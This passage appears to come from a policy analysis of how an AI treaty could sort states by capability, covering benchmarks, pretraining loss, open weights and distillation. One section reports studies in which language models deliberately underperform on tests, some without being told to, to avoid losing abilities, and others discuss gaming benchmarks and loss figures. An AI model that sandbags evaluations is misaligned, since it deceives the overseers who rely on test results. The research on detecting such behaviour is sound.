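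Collecting more results from the same tasks would not remove all the uncertainty in time horizons. METR found that fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Time horizons are therefore more reliable for measuring how fast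 AI is improving than for deciding whether one model has crossed a threshold.

In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models did poorly on those that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

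### Why test the model and not its inputs?

The main argument for a capability trigger is that it detects improvements from any source, including better algorithms, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which falls below the EU's training threshold, has an ECI of 139 in Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has 137, although it took far more computation to train. The intervals overlap, so the order is uncertain, but a training threshold between the two would have separated models with similar scores. Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year with reasoning models, compared with 6 for models that do not reason at length, and a compute threshold would have missed much of that difference.

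A capability trigger also doesn't require an estimate of *g*, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, on which experts disagree widely. If a score of 170 indicates a dangerous ability today, it should indicate roughly the same ability in three years, as long as the index still measures the same thing.

Companies already use triggers of this kind. Their frontier safety policies set capability thresholds at which they will strengthen security or other protections (Painter, 2025, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). In November 2026, ptd proposed in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* that companies devote a quarter of their computation to safety by the time a model reaches 205 on the ECI, and more after that.

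The 25% figure is the share of nuclear plants' capital costs spent on safety. The 205 figure comes from comparing the damage done by nuclear and AI disasters. ptd puts the worst nuclear disaster at $700 billion and the most damaging AI attack, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The best public model at the time had an ECI of 169. If the danger doubles every 5 points, matching the nuclear disaster takes seven to eight doublings, which gives a score between 203 and 208. At 14 points a year, the frontier would rise from 174 to 205 around the start of 2029.

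The proposal has the advantage of being concrete, but the evidence for its doubling rule is weak. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, but nobody has shown that doubling the horizon doubles the damage. ptd concedes that this assumption is heavily simplified. A treaty could adopt the same kind of trigger, with a duty attached to a published score, but it would need better evidence for the number.

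Even a carefully worded threshold can lead to disagreement. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI research that is met if progress is twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from a METR investigation that the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. This argument was over within days, but a government facing years of inspections would have reason to prolong a similar one.

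### Saturated, flawed and memorised tests

SWE-bench Verified shows how a good benchmark can stop being useful. It consists of 500 real software problems, each of which reviewers checked before OpenAI published the set in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the grading tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

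These two faults reinforce each other. Suppose 10% of the tasks reject every correct solution except the published one. A model that solves every task in its own way scores 90%, while a more contaminated model that has memorised the published solutions can score 100% and look more capable.

Developers can also contaminate a test deliberately by training on material similar to it. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do this more aggressively than other developers. *How to game the METR plot* argues that a developer could raise its model's measured time horizon this way, because only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range that mattered most for the leading models of the time. Under a treaty, this would cause false alarms, mainly about states whose companies were trying to impress customers.

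The usual remedy is to keep the questions secret. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private and will test a downloadable model only through a provider that stores none of the data. An inspectorate could do the same, but secrecy makes a result hard to contest. A state that thinks it has been wrongly reclassified will want to see the questions, and the inspectorate can't reuse any it has shown. A panel of experts from several states could review disputed questions in confidence, and the inspectorate could keep a reserve set for the next test.

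Even with sound questions, a score depends on how the tester runs the model. METR chooses the software that gives a model its tools and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks. It then makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterwards, people check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens to finish. This takes at least one to two weeks. Testers will make different choices, and Ho and colleagues note that the outside results they used generally came from varying set-ups. A treaty would have to specify the tools and a budget for each task. If the budget were $10 per task, the test would not detect that a model could break into a network for $1,000.

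### When a low score is the goal

Companies usually want high scores because they attract customers and investors. In April 2025 Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in a public ranking, where it did better than the version Meta released. Developers may also publish only their best results, so Epoch AI tries to limit such effects by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

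A state that wants to stay in the lower tier has an incentive to score low. It could submit an older model, give the model too little computation, or train it to fail. The model might not need to fail many tasks. Under the formula, a model with an ECI of 150 should solve 59% of WeirdML, and one with an ECI of 140 should solve 39%. If the better model failed a third of the tasks it could have solved, it would look ten points weaker, which is about nine months of frontier progress.

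Experiments show that models can score below their actual ability. In 2024, researchers led by Teun van der Weij got language models to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on ordinary tests. Apollo Research found that year that some models deliberately did worse at arithmetic, without being told to, after reading that a high score would make them lose abilities. So low scores can come from a developer's choice or from the model itself.

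Testers can detect models that hide their abilities, but not reliably. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported a 2025 exercise in which one team made such models and another tried to identify them. Questioning the models did not work well. Training them briefly on correct answers brought the hidden abilities back, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so a higher score did not prove deception. This uncertainty matters less for a treaty, because if a little extra training makes a model dangerous, its owner could do the same training, and so the higher score is the relevant one.

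Scholefield and colleagues cite the observation that a model that fails a dangerous-capability test is probably safe. This holds when the developer tries to get the best out of the model, but less so when the developer may make it underperform deliberately. Under a treaty, a low score would therefore be weak evidence of safety if the state had something to lose, although a high score on a secret test would still be good evidence of ability. Commercial pressure helps a little, because a company that advertises its model to customers will find it hard to explain a poor result to inspectors, but military laboratories don't face this pressure.

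### General ability and dangerous ability

The ECI measures general ability, but a treaty addresses particular harms. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low despite being very capable in their field. A single score also hides differences among general models. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their overall capability predicted and that several did worse on a test of recognising places in photographs, while Google's models tended to show the reverse. According to METR (2026), time horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, so a model with a horizon of five hours in software might manage only three to eight minutes on those tasks.

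Cyber capability is the easiest dangerous capability to test, because an attack in a closed network either works or fails. Epoch AI has a separate cyber index, which includes benchmarks that its general index leaves out. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight Chinese model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the weaknesses from published fixes that had not yet reached users. It failed against Chrome. A state with a model like this could do harm even if the model's general score were far below the record.

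Government institutes can now test much longer attacks. In April 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. The network had no active defenders, so the result is less informative about well-protected targets. In 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. It didn't need DeepSeek's cooperation because anyone can download the models. It concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind, but China would be unlikely to accept an American agency's verdict on its tier.

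Biology is harder to test because testers cannot let a model help someone make a weapon. Instead, they ask models questions about laboratory work, or compare how beginners perform safe experiments with and without a model. By late 2025, the British institute had found that models gave better advice on failed experiments than specialists with doctorates. That shows knowledge, but a beginner also needs materials and practical skill, and the tests provide little evidence of whether a model can make up for a lack of either.

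Tests are least settled for AI research. Automatic marking works for coding but not for choosing a promising research direction, which is where METR found models weakest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from the ECI with figures from inside two companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than test tasks, but the gap means that a trigger based on benchmarks could fire well before a state's models could do much research on their own.

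A treaty could set a separate trigger for each harm and move a state to a higher tier if any model assigned to it exceeded any of them. This would catch specialised models, but it would require more tests and produce more false alarms.

### Which model counts, and who may test it?

A public ranking can include only models that outsiders can use. The unreleased model behind OpenAI's fluid-flow solution, for example, had no entry. The ECI also requires at least four scores between 10% and 90%, so a model with few published results has no score. If a treaty counted only released models, a state could avoid reclassification by releasing nothing. The treaty should count the most capable model that a developer has finished training, including models for internal or military use, and perhaps saved versions of a model still in training.

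The treaty must also decide which state a model counts for. Epoch AI's table assigns Google DeepMind's Gemini models to both Britain and the United States. At the end of 2025, that gave Britain the highest score in the table, 154 for Gemini 3 Pro. Without the shared models, Britain's highest score was 117, for Stable Beluga 2, which its developer had built on a model from Meta. Britain's tier would therefore have depended almost entirely on how the treaty treated Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of an American company. The treaty would also have to settle whether a model counts for a state whose users have only downloaded it.

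Scientific advisers to the UN (2025) conclude that reports from developers cannot replace outside verification. For a capability trigger, an international tester would need at least the following:

| Access | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| A digital fingerprint of the model's parameters | The state submits a weaker model than the one it uses |
| A version that does not refuse dangerous requests | Refusals look like inability |
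| The developer's own tools and a large token budget | The model fails for lack of time or equipment |
| Permission to train the model further | Hidden abilities stay hidden |
| Training records and internal test results | Nobody learns that a better model exists |

Testers already have some of this access by agreement. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and also helps the British institute and the European AI Office. But companies decide what to show. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted, but readers had to trust its judgement. Two rival governments might not trust a tester that much, particularly one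 from the other side.

Developers' own benchmark results are no substitute for a common set of tests. Anthropic, for example, has adapted Epoch AI's index for internal use with hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own, and the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. A treaty's testers would have to run the common tests themselves, inside the developer's buildings or in a shared facility where neither side could copy the model or the questions.

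A full test would be more intrusive than counting chips, which inspectors can do without learning how a model works. It would give foreigners access to what may be a state's most valuable technology and show them what it could do as a weapon. States might accept this for a few declared models above a certain training size. It is hard to imagine them accepting it for every model that a military laboratory has trained.

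## Could pretraining loss serve as a middle measure?

Pretraining loss is much quicker to measure than a model's capabilities, and the test involves no dangerous tasks. It is a base model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training. The tester notes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). If a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 10% and 80%, then

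loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.30 + 0.22) / 4 ≈ 1.15

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so loss is also called log-perplexity. The perplexity here is about 3.2, which means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. Lower loss is better, so a state would cross a loss trigger when the loss of one of its models fell below the trigger value.

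Loss lies between the input indicators and the capability indicators. It can fall because a developer used more computation, better data or better algorithms, whereas a FLOP count measures only computation. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient.

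There is also some evidence that loss predicts ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that models of different sizes with the same loss did about equally well on the same tasks. On some tasks, models scored no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, which is the kind of threshold treaty drafters would want. But these models shared a dataset, a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and an architecture, which rival states' models would not. Pretraining loss also doesn't measure the abilities that reinforcement learning and longer reasoning add later.

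### OpenAI's curve and the case for common limits

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a huge amount of text. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

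Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives these values:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
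| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 |

METR fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in OpenAI's data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so an annual measurement could come too late.

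The break may reflect OpenAI's circumstances more than AI progress in general. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. The company may have fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then used chips it already had for larger runs. gw treats this as the default explanation but does not claim it is right. Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of the measurement, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The post doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

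The flat part of the curve is a bigger problem for a treaty. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4, yet Don't Worry About the Vase finds little difference in their loss. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, so a loss trigger would have registered hardly any of it.

It is also unclear which loss value a treaty should use as the trigger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could link a loss of 0.76 to mathematical discoveries only after a model had made them. But for the same reason, nobody can say in advance how much computation makes a model dangerous, and loss at least reflects improvements in pretraining efficiency. A METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers loss a much better basis for limits than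 computation alone because so much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently.

### A loss limit can stop the weaker model first

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The first is that it doesn't register reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) ("Research from Anthropic") lists Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

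| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. As a treaty trigger, it would put a state with GPT-4.5 in the upper tier and a state with o3 in the lower one. Raising the limit to 0.903 would include o3, but GPT-4o's loss is only about 0.001 above that, and it scores 22 points lower than o3. A difference in loss that small could easily come from the choice of test text.

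Anthropic's own models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Outsiders cannot reproduce these scores, and the examples come from a period when pretraining was changing little and reinforcement learning was improving quickly, which is when loss should be least informative.

Kaplan also objects that a limit would change what developers do. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, explains that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a model may learn to reach them in ways its developer did not intend. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A treaty trigger would create a similar incentive even if it banned nothing, since a state could stop pretraining just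 above the loss threshold, spend its remaining compute on reinforcement learning, and stay in the lower tier.

### How fast does capability rise at the same loss?

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a loss limit would miss. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured each base model's perplexity and fitted an equation that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from that perplexity and the release date. The equation explains 90% of the variation in scores.

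At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year, so capability at fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with an interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at best halve the speed of progress. A fixed trigger would also correspond to more capable models over time. If a treaty set it at the loss where models now score 150, models with that loss would score about 171 three years later.

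Ivanov warns that the result may not carry over to the leading companies' closed models. The developers of the models in the sample also faced no limit on loss. If they had, they would probably have put more effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and capability at fixed loss might have risen faster. The sample is small and omits DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on Ivanov's machine. The 52% estimate stayed within the error bars when Ivanov varied the method, but restricting the sample to one laboratory's models could change it considerably.

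### Different scales and cheap ways to look worse

OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two curves fall but not their levels. Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. If two models each have a total loss of 800 on a passage, but one tokenizer splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 900, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.89. Dividing by the number of characters instead would give both the same figure. Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

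Training data can distort the comparison too. A model trained on a lot of code will predict code well, whatever else it can do. Patel and Han used simple benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed dataset, which they considered unsuitable for comparing models trained on different data. Ivanov got more encouraging results when testing every model on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. Perplexities on the three mixtures correlated strongly, and the choice of mixture made little difference to the 52%. Results on individual datasets agreed less well, so a treaty should use several.

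Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it can be as capable as any other model. A subtler version would be enough to defeat a trigger. Take a model with a loss of 0.76 and make it assign a probability of one in a million to a symbol that accounts for 1% of the test text. Each occurrence now contributes 13.8, and the loss rises to

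0.99 × 0.76 + 0.01 × 13.8 ≈ 0.89

which is almost as high as GPT-4's. If the developer had trained the model to write a different symbol instead, ordinary software could change it back, and users would notice nothing.

Inspectors could catch this trick by looking at the error on each token, or by training the model briefly on ordinary text to see whether its loss drops sharply. Other methods would look more like normal practice. Kaplan's remaining objection, according to oaoage, is that developers can change the figure through how they organise training or format the test. For example, a developer could end "pretraining" early and feed in the rest of the text during a later stage. The base model would then have a higher loss, even though the finished model was just as good.

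### What would a treaty have to add?

These proposals concern companies, which could each follow their own curve and adopt limits voluntarily. A treaty that sorts states would first need a common test text. The text would have to be newer than the models' training data, stay secret until the test, and include several languages, so that a model trained mainly on Chinese would not look weak because it was tested only on English.

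The text would also have to be long. If the error on a single token has a standard deviation of 2, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 2 / √1,000,000 = 0.002, as large as the reported difference between GPT-4o and o3. A hundred million tokens would reduce the standard error to 0.0002. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real standard error would be somewhat larger.

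Inspectors would have to replace the text once developers had seen it, and the new text might be easier or harder to predict. Inspectors could correct for this by running the same few downloadable models on both texts. If those models' losses were 0.05 higher on the new text, inspectors would raise the trigger by roughly 0.05.

Inspectors would also need secure access to base models, which companies with closed models normally do not offer to the public. Testing a finished model would not work well, because training after pretraining changes the probabilities it gives to ordinary text. But inspectors would not need to see the parameters. The developer could load the model onto a sealed computer in its own building, and the inspectors could supply the text and take away only the losses. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, a test on 100 million tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.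 A server with eight H100s could do that in under two hours at 40% utilisation, if the model fits in its memory. By comparison, METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon.

As with benchmark tests, it is harder to show that the model on the sealed computer is the one that matters and that the developer has no better one elsewhere. OpenAI's chart, for example, includes an unreleased model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as the company's internal risk teams have. Such evaluators could verify a loss figure, but Anthropic would be inviting them, while a treaty would require governments to admit evaluators they had not chosen.

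The treaty would then assign each base model to a state, for instance by the nationality of its developer, and measure each state by the lowest loss among its models. It would have to specify what happens when a developer in one state pretrains a model and a developer in another finishes it, because the pretraining loss would be the same however much the second developer had added.

Loss has a shorter lag than benchmark scores. Developers track it throughout a training run and can often predict its final value. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, each trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A treaty could require developers to report such forecasts before a large run begins, and inspectors could later compare them with the actual loss.

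Inspectors could also use loss to check declared training computation. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training FLOP, and an inspectorate could draw that chart for every declared model. Suppose most developers needed about 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a certain loss and one declared only 10²⁵. That developer might have left out part of the run or trained on text very similar to the test. It might also be ten times as efficient, which is plausible because Mertens and colleagues found differences of up to 61-fold between companies. The declaration would then be honest, but the state would be closer to a dangerous capability than the declared FLOP suggested.

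## Does a state count as advanced if it downloaded or copied its models?

A state can get a capable model without doing a large training run itself. It can pay for access to a foreign company's service, download open weights (parameters that a developer has published), fine-tune a downloaded model, train its own model on a foreign model's outputs (distillation), or steal a model's weights.

| Route | What the state can do | Computation it needs | Can another state cut it off? | What registers it |
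|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid access | Use the model within the provider's rules | Almost none | Yes, within hours | The provider's customer records |
| Open weights | Run the model without those rules | Chips to run it | Not once it has the file | Benchmark scores, if downloaded models count |
| Fine-tuning | Adapt the model and remove its safeguards | A small training run | Not once it has the file | Benchmark scores; the largest training run only if the original training counts |
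| Distillation | Give its own model some of another model's skills | A small training run and the other model's answers | Partly, by blocking accounts | Benchmark scores, but usually not pretraining loss |
| Theft | Whatever the owner can do with the model | Chips to run it | Not once it has the file | Perhaps nothing |

### Paid access can end overnight

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Fable and Mythos models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic argued that it could comply only by disabling the two models for everyone, so American customers lost access too (Fortune, 2026). The order ended on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*), and Anthropic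 said it would begin restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026).

For 19 days, foreign governments and companies that relied on these models had to use something else. If paid access counted towards a state's tier, many states could have dropped a tier on 12 June and risen again on 1 July, with no change in their own chips, staff or models. A treaty should therefore count a hosted model towards the tier of the state that can switch it off. Customers can still do harm with the model while they have access, but the provider can refuse requests, close accounts and keep records for inspectors.

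### Downloadable models are a few months behind

The usual way to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models is to take an open model's score and find the earliest date on which a closed model reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used this method and found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 3.4 months behind on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it had put the gap at three months, or 7 points.

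The gap between open-weight and closed models seems to be longer in cyber tasks. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. That is a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten in earlier tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 in October.

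The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may come from testers running open models through outside companies, since poor service can lower a score. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap widens when a leading company finds a new way to train models and narrows as others work out how to copy it.

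Even so, an ability that only the leading companies have today could be available to every state within a year, and perhaps before a treaty's next annual review. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. It beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026).

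A state doesn't need many chips to run such a model. Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes when stored at 4 bits per parameter. That fits in the memory of three servers with eight H100s each, which totals 1.92 terabytes. Almost any government could afford the 24 chips, which would cost about $750,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give.

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would at least know about the servers running Kimi K3, because states must declare any cluster with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. Kimi K3 needs more than the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that 16 H100s have. Smaller models fit within that limit, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

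### How much fine-tuning would a treaty allow?

Developers usually train open-weight models to refuse dangerous requests. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out that these safeguards are easy to bypass because nobody controls who uses the model. Fine-tuning can also improve a model at a particular task.

Scher and colleagues' separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training would apply here. Any training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, even continued training on ordinary text, so a developer can't use the higher limit for new models.

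Under the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, a state could still train a model with 37 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-R1, on another 10²³ / (6 × 37 × 10⁹) ≈ 450 billion tokens. Inspectors would not be told about the first 45 billion, because monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP. So the limit would stop a state from using very heavy reinforcement learning to turn a downloaded model into a much stronger general one, but it would not stop the state from removing the model's safeguards or adapting it to a narrow military task.

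### How distillation works

In distillation a stronger model, the teacher, helps to train a weaker one, the student. In its original form, the student learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives to the possible next tokens. For each token, training minimises

−Σ *qᵥ* ln *pᵥ*

where *qᵥ* is the teacher's probability for token *v* and *pᵥ* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens 60%, 30% and 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The sum is 0.99. It can't fall below 0.90, the value it reaches when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

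Companies that sell access to a model rarely reveal all these probabilities, so the student's developer usually has only the text of the teacher's answers. The developer collects these, removes the bad ones and trains the student to predict the rest, as it would with any other text. Most of the current dispute is about this simpler method.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said the method appeals to developers who are short of chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can then train on it repeatedly.

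### How much ability does distillation transfer?

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives mathematics scores (AIME and MATH) and science scores (GPQA) for DeepSeek-R1 and for smaller models trained on its answers.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
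| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student scores 86% as high as its teacher on MATH but only 36% as high on the harder AIME. On GPQA, it scores only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. An easy benchmark can make a student look almost as capable as its teacher.

About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Training the 32-billion-parameter student model on them takes 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10⁹ ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One server with eight H100s could do it in about three days at 40% utilisation. The training run would use a thirteenth of the computation at which monitoring begins in Scher and colleagues' draft, so inspectors would not learn of it.

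The teacher's answers are also inexpensive. Simon Willison's estimate for GPT-6 Astra implies a price of about $50 per million tokens, so 4 billion tokens would cost about $200,000.

These figures leave out the training of the base model that became the student. With that training included, Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a developer come close to broad frontier abilities with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. The reduction can be much larger for narrow abilities.

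Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence on distillation is weak because the available examples measure different things. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. Developers probably still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build a model that reasons well across many kinds of task.

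### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

In a joint cybersecurity advisory on 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

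Some of the dates are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list of distilled models includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after the first versions of R1 and V3, and so could only have contributed to later DeepSeek models.

There is other evidence of large-scale copying. According to Lawfare, Anthropic said in February that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, four times the number it took to distil R1.

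China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures if the US government acted on them, Chen and Li report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use. In July it had said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

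Chinese officials made a similar argument in private talks in Chengdu in July, according to an American official cited by AsiaOne. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

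Both descriptions could be right, because distillation could be the largest single factor without explaining the whole result. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. If distillation reduces the computation a developer needs by a factor of three to six, a developer with a tenth of its rival's computation must still make up a remaining gap of 1.7 to 3.3 times in other ways. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that the copies do not have the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

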